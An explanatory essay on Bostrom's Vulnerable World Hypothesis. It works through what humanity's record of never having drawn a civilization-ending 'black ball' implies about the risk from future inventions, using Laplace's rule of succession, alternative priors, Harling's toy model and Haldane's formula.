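# The urn of inventions: what never having drawn a black ball tells us

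## The urn of inventions and what counts as a black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball stands for a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and gray balls do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent something once the knowledge is out. So far humanity has drawn many white balls, a fair number of gray ones and no black ones.

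The worry is older than the urn. In the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself. The *Vulnerable world hypothesis* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes that speech as an early and imprecise version of Bostrom's idea. Russell was talking about atomic weapons, and Bostrom extends the question to everything that anyone might ever invent. His urn also treats the history of invention as a sample, a long run of draws of which none has been fatal. How much this record tells us about the balls still in the urn depends first on what counts as a black ball.

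### What the clean record covers

Bostrom uses "technology" in a very broad sense. Machines count, and so do scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes. The number of draws so far is therefore enormous. It is also vague, because nothing in the picture settles whether the steam engine was one ball or several hundred. The overall effect on people has been good: the human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. (Bostrom finds the effect on other animals harder to assess, given factory farming.)

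Humanity's record of never having drawn a black ball would be broken only if a civilization destroyed itself with its own invention. Bostrom allows that European advances in ocean travel and warfare could count as a black-ball event for the societies they ruined in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, but those societies had not invented the technology. Two other cases come closer. According to Jared Diamond, the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom classes these as "cultures" or local populations, so he does not count them against the record. That choice is open to some argument. Humanity taken as a single civilization has not drawn a black ball, but if each isolated society had its own urn, a few of the balls drawn would be black or nearly black.

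### When a ball counts as black

The words "by default" are important in the definition because they allow for an exception. In *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), an onstage interview, Chris Anderson of TED described a black ball as one that inevitably brings destruction. Bostrom at once added an exception for a civilization that leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is the world's present state. Governments lack the surveillance and policing to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People and states also have a wide mix of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

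The vulnerable world hypothesis, put briefly, is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it holds that continued technological progress will sooner or later give humanity capabilities that are extremely likely to devastate civilization, except in a world that has moved far enough away from the semi-anarchic default condition. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis and still expect civilization to survive, since a world with far stronger policing and global governance might withstand a black ball.

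The short and exact versions differ in two ways. Several inventions that look harmless individually might together supply the fatal capabilities, and then no single ball would be black. The exact version also requires that people attain the fatal capabilities. If the urn holds a black ball that nobody ever draws, the short version is true and the exact version is false. This is a real possibility, since people will probably never find most possible technologies, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) remarks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, because the search space is exponentially large.

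Nor is a ball's color fixed once and for all. Nielsen points out that fire is much easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws, and that a pathogen's power to cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets. Bostrom allows for this by letting vulnerabilities open and close. The discovery of an easy way to make nuclear explosions would open one, and an affordable defense against them would close it. "Black" is therefore shorthand for black when drawn at a certain time into a certain world. (Bostrom also loosens the metaphor in other ways, with textured balls and balls tied together, but the plain urn is enough to start with.)

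Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings about devastation, as if anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, as if a nuclear power could attack without fear of retaliation.
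- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each gain from doing something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident, as if a physics experiment converted the Earth into strange matter.

Among the possible sources of a black ball Bostrom names synthetic biology, atomically precise manufacturing, swarms of killer drones and artificial intelligence.

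Whether a ball is gray or black depends on how easy the technology is to use as well as how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks this might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability, because most cities would probably escape. If the same people could spend that year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years in its present condition.

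Actual nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom counts them as a gray ball. *How vulnerable is the world?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe, 2021), which restates the argument for general readers, does the same. That classification can only be provisional, because nine states had such weapons when Bostrom wrote, and a ball drawn in the 1940s could still turn out darker than it has looked. Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) extends this to the earlier discovery of quantum mechanics, which would turn out to have been a black ball if a nuclear war killed billions, though nobody would have predicted that at the time. Strictly, then, we can say only that no ball has turned out black yet.

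### How much destruction is enough

Bostrom's threshold is also lower than "destroys" suggests. He counts civilization as devastated if an event kills 15 percent of the world's population, cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade, or does something at least as bad. Today, 15 percent of the population is roughly 1.2 billion people. Bostrom calculates that, as a share of everyone alive, this is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and most of that loss was recovered within a few years. Tabarrok cites an earlier near miss, the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10 percent of humanity. No recorded event has met Bostrom's standard either, but some came closer to it than to destroying civilization.

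Bostrom sets the bar this low because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies, such as mass surveillance or something close to world government, and a disaster well short of extinction could be bad enough for that. In a stricter version of the hypothesis, meant for other purposes, some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe, which is the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent ruin of its prospects. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a forum post that uses the urn to estimate future danger, adopts a similarly strict standard, in which black balls lead to human extinction.

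The choice of standard affects how we should interpret the historical record. A technology that killed a billion people would be a black ball by the lower standard and a dark gray one by the stricter standard. It would also leave billions of people to record what had happened, whereas extinction would leave nobody. The same history can therefore be better evidence about black balls that leave survivors than about those that cause extinction.

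### Bostrom's own view

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false. Bostrom and van der Merwe take the same position two years later. In the TED interview, Anderson asked whether there is a "death ball" in our future. Bostrom answered that it was hard to say, that there "might well be various black balls in the urn", and that there might also be golden balls that would help protect against the black ones. When asked how likely doom was, he gave no figure and said the answer depends on who is asking and on where one sets the threshold for devastation.

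Bostrom also does not calculate anything from the clean record. Apart from a remark that humanity has been lucky, the record plays little part in his argument, which relies mainly on imagined cases. For example, atomic bombs might have been easy to build, and people could not have ruled this out before doing the research. This is a good reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it is less help in estimating how probable the hypothesis is. Some estimate is needed, because Bostrom also says that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to that probability. A long history of safe invention is the obvious evidence to try first.

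### How many black balls, and whether there are any

We might hope to learn two things from that history. The first is what share of the balls in the urn are black. If draws are random, this is also the chance that any given draw is black, so it is what matters to someone worried about the next invention or the next decade. The second is whether the urn holds any black balls at all, which is the vulnerable world hypothesis in its short form. This matters most to someone who expects people to keep inventing until there is nothing left to invent. Balls never go back, so if people keep drawing, even a single black ball must eventually come out.

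The answers can differ completely. If an urn holds one black ball among a billion, the share of black balls is negligible, and a thousand random draws have only a one-in-a-million chance of including the black one. But the urn still contains a black ball, and people who emptied it would draw it.

Nielsen describes a planet on which something similar could happen. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand consists of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coat of magnesium oxide. Fires do not occur there, since carbon dioxide smothers them. But magnesium burns so hot that it can break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen this releases. If someone made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the sand could catch fire and the fire could spread across the surface. (Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry.) The inhabitants might invent things safely for a very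 long time and still be living in a vulnerable world. The idea of such a fire would seem absurd to them until they understood a good deal of chemistry.

Tabarrok takes about one black ball to 500 million white ones as a reasonable upper bound on the share of black balls, but holds that statistics cannot decide whether any exist until somebody draws one or the urn is empty. Nielsen also doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even if a cheap invention wiped out humanity, that would not show that such an end had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen still thinks that knowledge can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable. There is a continuum of positions between the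 two.

### What safe draws do to a belief

"More or less plausible" has an exact meaning in probability theory. Start with some hypotheses about the urn and give each a probability before looking at the evidence; this is its prior. Then ask how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence that actually turned up; this is its likelihood. The probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is its posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

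P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior of hypothesis H, P(E | H) is the likelihood of evidence E, and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, found by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the results.

For example, suppose an urn holds ten balls, of which none, one or five are black. Each of these three hypotheses has a prior probability of one third. Someone draws four balls at random without replacement, and none is black.

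If no ball is black, four safe draws were certain, so the likelihood is 1. If one ball is black, it is equally likely to be drawn in any of the ten positions. Six of those positions are still to come, so the likelihood is 6/10. If five are black, the likelihood is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7, or 1/42.

| Black balls among the ten | Prior | Likelihood of four safe draws | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1 | 62% |
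| One | 33% | 0.6 | 37% |
| Five | 33% | 0.024 | 1% |

The probability that the urn holds any black ball has fallen from 67 percent to 38 percent. The chance that the next ball is black has fallen proportionally more, from 20 percent to about 7 percent. The likelihood ratios explain the difference. Four safe draws favor "none" over "five" by 42 to 1, which is strong evidence, but they favor "none" over "one" by only 5 to 3.

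Even 5 to 3 overstates the evidence, because four draws removed nearly half the urn. With a single black ball among a thousand, the probability of four safe draws is 0.996, so seeing them would barely change anyone's opinion about whether that ball was there. These figures also assume that every remaining ball is equally likely to be drawn next, and that somebody would survive to record a black draw. Both assumptions are open to dispute for inventions, though they are harmless for balls in a jar.

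The conclusion also depends on the priors, which the draws do not supply. A pessimist who began with a 90 percent probability that exactly one ball in ten was black, and 10 percent that none were, would still put the probability of a black ball at 84 percent after the four safe draws. Two people can therefore agree on every likelihood and still reach very different conclusions, which is one way to understand how Bostrom could consider the question open despite thousands of years of safe invention.

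Tabarrok's "undecidable" is therefore right in the sense that no run of safe draws can prove the urn has no black ball while any ball remains inside. But it is too strong, because each safe draw shifts the odds toward an urn without one, though perhaps only very slightly.

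## Estimating the share of black balls from a run of safe draws

The ten-ball example compared only three hypotheses, but the share of black balls in the urn of inventions could be anything from zero to one. Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the same difficulty in 1774, when he asked how to predict the next event from a run of past ones. He treated every possible share as equally likely before the first draw. With this assumption, called a uniform prior, we can calculate the probability that the next ball is black after a run of safe draws.

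### The rule of succession

If the urn is so large that removing some balls leaves the share of black balls, s, unchanged, then each draw is safe with probability 1 − s. The probability that n draws in a row are safe is (1 − s)^n, which is the likelihood of the clean record. Since the prior is flat, the posterior density is this likelihood scaled to have a total area of 1. The area under (1 − s)^n between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the posterior density of s is (n + 1)(1 − s)^n.

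To find the chance that the next m draws are all safe, average (1 − s)^m over that posterior:

P(next m all safe | n safe so far) = (n + 1) × ∫ (1 − s)^(n + m) ds = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n safe draws, the chance that at least one of the next m balls is black is m/(n + m + 1). For a single draw, this is 1/(n + 2), a result known as the rule of succession.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* reaches the same answer without calculus, using billiard balls that roll to random positions on a table. The first ball is a marker, and any later ball that stops to its left counts as black. The marker's unknown position represents the unknown share of black balls. If the next n balls all stop to its right, the marker is the leftmost of n + 1 balls. These leave n + 2 equally likely places for the next ball: one at each end and one in each gap. Only one of these places is to the left of the marker,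 so the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2).

After ten safe draws, the chance that the next is black is 1 in 12, and after a thousand it is 1 in 1,002. The chance that a long run of future draws will all be safe improves much less. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) point out in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that the formula gives exactly one half when m is n + 1, so someone who has made a million safe draws has only an even chance of making another million and one.

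The formula still holds when balls are never put back, as with inventions, even though the derivation assumed that s stays fixed and each safe draw now slightly raises the share of black balls among those that remain. The philosopher C. D. Broad showed this in 1918 for a finite urn of any size, taking every possible number of black balls as equally likely. (Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found the same result in 1799, according to Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*.) For example, if we treat all eleven possible compositions of a ten-ball urn as equally likely and draw four safe balls, the chance that the fifth is black is 1 in 6, the same as for an urn of a billion balls. We therefore don't need to know how many inventions are possible to use the rule.

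### What the rule takes for granted

Zabell explains the coincidence through exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the draws carries no information. Any sequence of safe and black draws is then as probable as the same outcomes in any other order. Random draws from an urn satisfy this with or without replacement. Conversely, if we judge a finite series of events to be exchangeable, we can treat them mathematically exactly like draws from an urn of unknown composition, whether or not anything resembling an urn exists. W. E. Johnson, a logician at Cambridge, stated the condition in 1924, after a long dispute over whether nature is like an urn.

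For inventions, exchangeability means that a black ball was as likely to turn up among the first thousand technologies as among the latest thousand. This assumption fails if inventions become more dangerous over time, and the rule of succession can then be badly wrong. Applied to birthdays, the rule gives a ten-year-old a probability of 11/12 of living another year and an 80-year-old 81/82. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) cites this as a case where the rule does not apply, because the years are not independent and we already know a good deal about aging.

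Prior knowledge is a separate problem. In a notorious example, Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics ridiculed this for more than a century, mostly without quoting his next sentence, in which he said that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates days and seasons. His calculation was for a person who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far.

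With inventions, we know what the past technologies were and roughly how they work, so we can often see why they did not destroy anything. We can be sure that the zipper is not a black ball without a statistical argument. The rule uses none of this knowledge and treats the zipper and the atomic bomb as identical safe draws. It also assumes, as the ten-ball example did, that someone would survive to count a black draw.

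The remaining assumption is the uniform prior, which Zabell calls the rule's Achilles's heel. It treats every composition of the urn as equally likely before the first draw. The rule needs this assumption because exchangeability alone does not yield 1/(n + 2).

### A bound that needs no prior

Someone who distrusts the uniform prior can use the likelihood alone and ask how large the share s could be before n safe draws in a row become surprising, meaning that their probability falls below 5 percent. The limit is the value of s for which (1 − s)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − s) ≈ −3. For small s, ln(1 − s) ≈ −s, so the limit is about 3/n.

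If every draw so far has been safe, the share of black balls is, at 95 percent confidence, below roughly 3 divided by the number of draws. So 500 safe inventions put the share below 0.6 percent, and 10,000 put it below 0.03 percent. Medical statisticians use the same shortcut. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the rate of bad reactions is below 1 in 500 at 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

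The 95 percent is a property of the method, not the probability that the urn's share of black balls is below 3/n. If the share were above 3/n, n draws with no black ball would occur less than one time in twenty. The uniform prior also happens to give a posterior probability of about 5 percent that the share is above 3/n, so the two approaches agree on this question.

Even a tight upper bound on the share of black balls can leave the risk from future draws very uncertain. If the share equals the 95 percent upper limit from n safe draws, the next m draws are all safe with probability 0.05^(m/n), which is 5 percent when m equals n. So a clean record of any length is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with anything from a practically zero chance to a 95 percent chance of a black ball in an equally long run of future draws. To get a single number from that range, we need a prior and the number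 of future draws relative to past ones.

### Harling's four estimates

In *A toy model for technological existential risk* (November 2020), Robert Harling used the rule of succession to estimate the chance of human extinction within the next century. The formula needs n, the number of draws so far, and m, the number in the coming century. Nobody has a count of inventions, so he counted other things that might rise and fall with the number of inventions.

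He first counted each year as one draw. If people have been inventing things since farming began, they have made about 10,000 draws, and the next century adds 100. The chance of a black ball in that century is then 100/10,101, or 1 percent. But most technology is much more recent. Counting only the last 250 years raises the chance to 100/351, or 28 percent.

The number of people has also risen steeply since 1750, so he next counted each year of one person's life as one draw. People have lived about 6.2 × 10^11 such years since 1750, and ten billion people living through the next century would add 10^12, which gives a chance of 62 percent. (The post also misprints the future figure as 10 × 10^12, which would give 94 percent.) Finally, he counted each $1 billion of GDP as one draw. The world has produced about $3.94 × 10^15 since 1750 and, with growth of 2 percent a year, would produce $3.76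 × 10^16 over the next hundred years, which gives a chance of 90 percent.

| What counts as a draw | Draws so far (n) | Next century (m) | m/n | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| A year since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 | 28% |
| A person-year since 1750 | 6.2 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 1.6 | 62% |
| $1 billion of GDP since 1750 | 3.94 × 10^6 | 3.76 × 10^7 | 9.5 | 90% |

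The world, including its history and clean record, is the same in every row, but the answer goes from nearly negligible to nearly certain.

In 1847 Augustus De Morgan, the English logician who did most to spread Laplace's ideas in Britain, described a result similar to the one in the last row. In a passage that Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, he supposed that 100 instances had been examined and found alike, and that 1,000 remained. The odds are then 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining ones being like the first 100, which means a 91 percent chance that at least one differs. De Morgan admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions" but thought it as rational as any other result of the theory. He thought our stronger everyday confidence comes from other knowledge, and that the formula gives only the minimum confidence that repetition alone can support.

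### Why only the ratio matters

When n is large, the 1 in m/(n + m + 1) is negligible and the chance is very nearly m/(n + m). Dividing top and bottom by n turns this into r/(1 + r), where r is m/n. The chance therefore depends only on the ratio of future to past inventive activity. If a draw were $1 million of GDP instead of $1 billion, both n and m would be a thousand times larger and the 90 percent figure would not change.

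Harling noticed by experiment that the unit of time made little difference, but said he had not shown mathematically why. Two years later, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) worked out the general case in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If an event has not happened in a period T, and we divide time into ever shorter trials, the chance that it does not happen in a further period t tends to 1/(1 + t/T). After 250 years without a black ball, the chance of drawing one in the next 100 years is therefore 28.6 percent, compared with 28.5 percent if we assume yearly draws.

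The length of a trial does affect the estimate when there are few draws. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists estimating the chance of an earthquake in the next decade, in a region that has had none for the past decade. One treats the past decade as a single trial and gets 1/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48 percent. As the trials get shorter, the estimate approaches 50 percent. The two disagree because each puts a uniform prior on a different quantity. Before seeing the record, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11. Counting Harling's 250 years as five half-centuries, with two to come, likewise lowers the estimate from 28 percent to 25 percent. This error is small compared with the gap between the rows of his table.

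Those gaps come from differences in r. The coming century is 40 percent as long as the record since 1750 when measured in years, but more than nine times as large when measured in GDP, because output grows. Each time cumulative activity doubles, m equals n, and the chance of having drawn no black ball halves. Harling's GDP figures amount to about 3.4 doublings in the next hundred years, so the chance of drawing no black ball in that time is one half to the power 3.4, or a little under 10 percent. In this model, a civilization whose cumulative output doubled every thirty years would face a 50 percent risk of drawing a black ball in each thirty-year period, however long its safe record, for as long as the growth lasted.

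The result also depends heavily on the growth forecast. Harling's total for the next century implies current output of roughly $120 trillion a year. If output stayed flat at that level, r would be about 3 rather than 9.5, and the chance would be 75 percent.

Exchangeability gives a test for choosing a measure, though the test is hard to apply. Equal amounts of activity, as counted by the right measure, should be equally likely to produce a black ball. Years since farming began fail this test badly, because a year in which a few million people farmed with stone tools was surely less likely to produce a civilization-ending technology than a year in which billions of people had laboratories. Calendar years since 1750 have the same fault to a lesser degree. Person-years correct for population but treat a subsistence farmer and a chemist as equally inventive. GDP gives more weight to rich societies,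 which do more research, but it also includes things that have little to do with invention, such as haircuts and rent, and twice as much output need not mean twice as many inventions.

A direct measure of research seems better, but it would not settle the question if ideas become harder to find, because the same amount of research would then yield fewer draws. I think that 1 percent is too low for this model and that the model gives no good way to choose among the other three.

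### Changing the prior

The uniform prior has attracted as much criticism as the urn. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that it gives a share between 0 and 0.0001 the same probability as a share between 0.3456 and 0.3457. That seems wrong, because many processes produce an outcome only in rare edge cases, while we rarely have a reason to expect a share in the second range. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the related objection that the rule gives an event a 50 percent chance on the first trial, and so tends to overestimate the chance of things that have never happened.

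A uniform prior is an even odder starting point when the draws are small, because it makes the chance of n safe draws 1/(n + 1). Someone who applied the rule in 1750, counting each billion dollars of GDP as a draw, would have given humanity about one chance in four million of reaching the present. With yearly draws, the chance would have been 1 in 251. The choice of unit greatly affects how lucky our survival since 1750 looks, though it hardly affects the forecast for the next century.

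Statisticians also use other priors to represent ignorance. The best known, Harold Jeffreys's, has a density proportional to 1/√(s(1 − s)), which puts more weight on shares close to 0 or 1. After n safe draws, it gives a chance of 1/(2n + 2) that the next ball is black, about half of Laplace's figure. The chance that none of the next m balls is black is approximately √(n/(n + m)), compared with n/(n + m) under Laplace's rule.

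For Harling's four measures, Jeffreys's prior gives 0.5, 15.5, 38 and 69 percent, instead of 1, 28, 62 and 90. With either prior, the estimate depends only on the ratio m/n, and the choice of measure affects it more than the choice of prior. But the differences between the priors are large enough to change how a person might feel about the next century.

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, find the disagreement troubling in principle. They question why two priors that both express ignorance should give different answers from the same data. They propose a method that requires no prior, and for an unbroken run its estimate generally falls between the other two. They describe the numerical differences as small, which is fair for a single draw. After ten safe draws, Laplace's rule gives an 8.3 percent chance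 that the next ball is black, and Jeffreys's prior gives 4.5 percent. Over a future several times longer than the past, the gap between their estimates of the chance of drawing at least one black ball grows to twenty percentage points or more.

Zabell is less troubled by the disagreement. He says that attempts to derive equal probabilities from ignorance alone have failed, and that alternatives are equally probable "when we judge them to be so." On this view, anyone who uses a prior has to defend it.

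One way to defend a prior is with outside knowledge. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* does this for another unprecedented event, the development of artificial general intelligence, using a family of rules that includes Laplace's. Each rule takes four inputs: the probability of the event on the first trial, a number of "virtual successes" that determines how fast the estimate responds to evidence, a starting date, and a definition of a trial. Harling varied the last two but kept Laplace's values for the first two. Jeffreys's prior keeps Laplace's first-trial probability of one half but reduces the virtual successes from one to one half.

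Lowering the first-trial probability can have a larger effect. Suppose someone in 1750 had put the chance of a black ball in the first year at 1 in 1,000, and kept one virtual success. After 250 safe years, the chance for the next year would be 1 in 1,250, and the chance for the next century about 7 percent instead of 28 percent. Laplace's rule would give the same estimates if the safe record were 998 years longer. The difficulty is knowing whether anyone in 1750 had grounds for choosing 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

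Or suppose someone doesn't know the order of magnitude of the share of black balls, and gives equal probability to each factor of ten between one in a billion and one. After the same 250 safe years, they should put the chance of drawing a black ball in the next century at only about 2 percent, because most of their remaining probability is on shares so small that a few hundred draws would probably not have revealed them.

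Nuño Sempere, commenting on Harling's post, called Laplace's law "really quite brutal" and said that in his experience its probabilities tend to be too high. He would also have given some probability to there being no black balls, whereas a uniform prior on the share gives that zero probability. Harling did not want anyone to take the model too literally. He concluded that, with so much more technological progress ahead than behind, the lack of harm so far cannot by itself make us very confident about the future. That conclusion is much better supported than his percentages, because it requires only a large m/n and a prior that does not already favor tiny shares.

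### Two urns

A simpler example separates what a clean record can establish from what the prior contributes. Suppose we are drawing from one of two urns, each equally likely at first. The chance of drawing a black ball is 0.1 percent in the safer urn and 1 percent in the riskier one. Both urns are large enough that these chances stay constant.

The safer urn would produce 500 safe draws in a row with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61, and the riskier urn with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. The ratio of these probabilities gives odds of about 92 to 1 in favor of the safer urn, so a run of 500 safe draws raises its probability from 50 percent to almost 99 percent.

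For the next 100 draws, the chance of at least one black ball is 9.5 percent if the urn is the safer one and 63 percent if it is the riskier one. Weighting these by the new probabilities gives 0.989 × 9.5 + 0.011 × 63, or about 10 percent, down from 36 percent before the first draw.

| Safe draws so far | Odds for the safer urn | Chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 36% |
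| 100 | 2.5 to 1 | 25% |
| 500 | 92 to 1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 8,500 to 1 | 9.5% |

Five hundred safe draws are strong evidence here, and they agree with the 3/n bound, which puts the share below 0.6 percent and so excludes the riskier urn. But the next 500 draws barely change the forecast. Once the riskier urn is out of the running, the chance settles at 9.5 percent, because nobody allowed for an urn safer than that one. (With the same 500 draws behind and 100 ahead, Laplace's rule gives 17 percent and Jeffreys's prior 9 percent.)

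The limitation is clearer if we add a third urn, with a 0.01 percent chance of a black ball per draw, and treat all three urns as equally likely at the start. Five hundred safe draws favor this urn over the 0.1 percent urn by only 1.6 to 1, since both would usually produce such a run. Yet including the third urn lowers the estimated chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws from 10 percent to under 5 percent. A run of n safe draws is strong evidence against shares well above 1/n, but does little to distinguish between shares below 1/n.

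## Whether the urn holds any black ball at all

The vulnerable world hypothesis, in its short form, is only that the share of black balls is above zero, so a single black ball anywhere in the urn would make it true. Its denial, that every ball is safe, is a universal generalization, like "all crows are black". Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any number of examples can make such a generalization probable.

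### A single black ball

Suppose the urn holds N balls, and either none of them is black or exactly one is. As in the ten-ball example, n safe draws have a likelihood of 1 if there is none. If there is one, their likelihood is 1 − n/N, the fraction of the urn still undrawn. Starting from even odds, the probability that the black ball is there falls to

(1 − n/N) / (2 − n/N)

Only the fraction of the urn that people have drawn, n/N, matters. The table also shows the results when the alternative to no black balls is ten in a large urn, again starting from a probability of 50 percent.

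| Fraction of the urn drawn, all safe | Probability of the one black ball | Probability of the ten black balls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.97% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | practically 0 |

A thousand safe draws from an urn of a million balls belong in the top row, and they barely change the probability that the urn holds one black ball. To lower that probability to 9 percent, people would have to draw nine tenths of the balls without finding a black one. Nobody knows N for inventions, and the inventions made so far may be a minute fraction of the possible ones.

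### Broad's result

Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, allowed for every number of black balls from 0 to N and gave each the same prior, 1/(N + 1). (His own example was a bag of counters, some of them perhaps not white.) By the rule of succession, the next ball after n safe draws is then safe with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the whole urn to be safe, every remaining draw must be safe too, and we can multiply the chances together:

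(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × N/(N + 1) = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. After 1,000 safe draws from a million balls, the chance that the urn has no black balls is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 percent. The chance that it has at least one is almost exactly the fraction of balls still undrawn. Someone who used this prior would be 99.9 percent sure that the urn held a black ball, and about as sure that the next ball drawn would be safe.

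Broad was concerned with laws of nature, such as the claim that all crows are black. Nobody has seen more than a tiny part of all the crows that ever were or will be, so on this reckoning the probability that the claim is true stays "vanishingly small". He thought even this was generous, because the calculation assumes that the hand is as likely to touch any one counter as any other and that only the drawing changes the bag's contents. If the non-white counters had collected in a pocket of the bag, a long run of white ones would be misleading. If a partition put some of the counters out of reach, the probability that all were white would be lower still. For an urn of a million balls with half behind the partition, his formula gives a chance of at most 4 in a billion that every ball is safe after 1,000 safe draws. Broad (1920), in *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, concluded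 that without some further premise about nature, induction is little more than "a guessing game in which we have so far had surprising luck".

Others had accepted this sort of result, a defense Zabell calls stonewalling. Augustus De Morgan, for example, wrote in 1838 that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future would match the past "in all time to come".

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys called Broad's result "preposterous", because it meant we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) quote his recollection in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. Jeffreys (1939) gave another example in *Theory of Probability*. He might have seen one in a thousand of the feathered animals in England. On Laplace's theory, the probability that all feathered animals have beaks would then be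 about 1 in 1,000, which "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

He traced the problem to the prior. Giving each extreme a probability of 1/(N + 1) amounts to being practically certain, without evidence, that the population is mixed. In the urn of a million, "no black balls" starts with a probability of about one in a million. A thousand safe draws multiply that by a thousand, but this raises it only to one in a thousand. The prior also makes exactly one black ball no more likely than exactly 400,000. Zabell calls such consequences the "hidden baggage" of the uniform prior. The 99.9 percent probability of a black ball therefore comes from the prior, which put it at 99.9999 percent before anyone drew a ball.

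### Giving "no black balls" its own prior

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had begun looking for a solution soon after Broad's paper appeared. In their first attempt, *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919), they pointed out that similar things tend to occur together, so a bag of one color is more likely at the outset than a bag with any particular mixture. They still conceded that a strictly universal law could not get a reasonable probability from experience alone. In later papers, according to Etz and Wagenmakers, they solved this by giving the general law its own prior probability, which does not shrink as the population grows.

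The biologist J. B. S. Haldane put this into a formula in 1932. Let k be the prior probability that there are no black balls, and spread the remaining 1 − k uniformly over every possible share. If there are no black balls, n safe draws are certain. With a uniform prior on the share, their probability is 1/(n + 1). The draws therefore favor "no black balls" by n + 1 to 1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(no black balls | n safe draws) = (n + 1)k / (nk + 1)

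If k, the initial probability that the urn holds no black ball, is one half, 250 safe draws raise that probability to 251/252, or 99.6 percent. Someone who began with k at 1 in 100 would reach 72 percent, and someone who began at 1 in 1,000 would reach 20 percent. Haldane noted that the probability approaches 1 as the draws continue, however small k is. Jeffreys found that it becomes substantial once the number of safe draws reaches about 1/k, so someone who began at 1 in 1,000 would need about a thousand safe draws to reach even odds.

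The forecasts change even more. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that with k at one half, the chance that the next ball is black falls from 1/(n + 2) to 1/(n + 2)². After 250 safe draws, the chance is 1 in 63,504 instead of 1 in 252. If we apply their formula for longer runs to Harling's yearly draws since 1750, the chance of a black ball in the next century drops from 28 percent to 0.11 percent. With his GDP measure, it drops from 90 percent to about 1 in 4 million.

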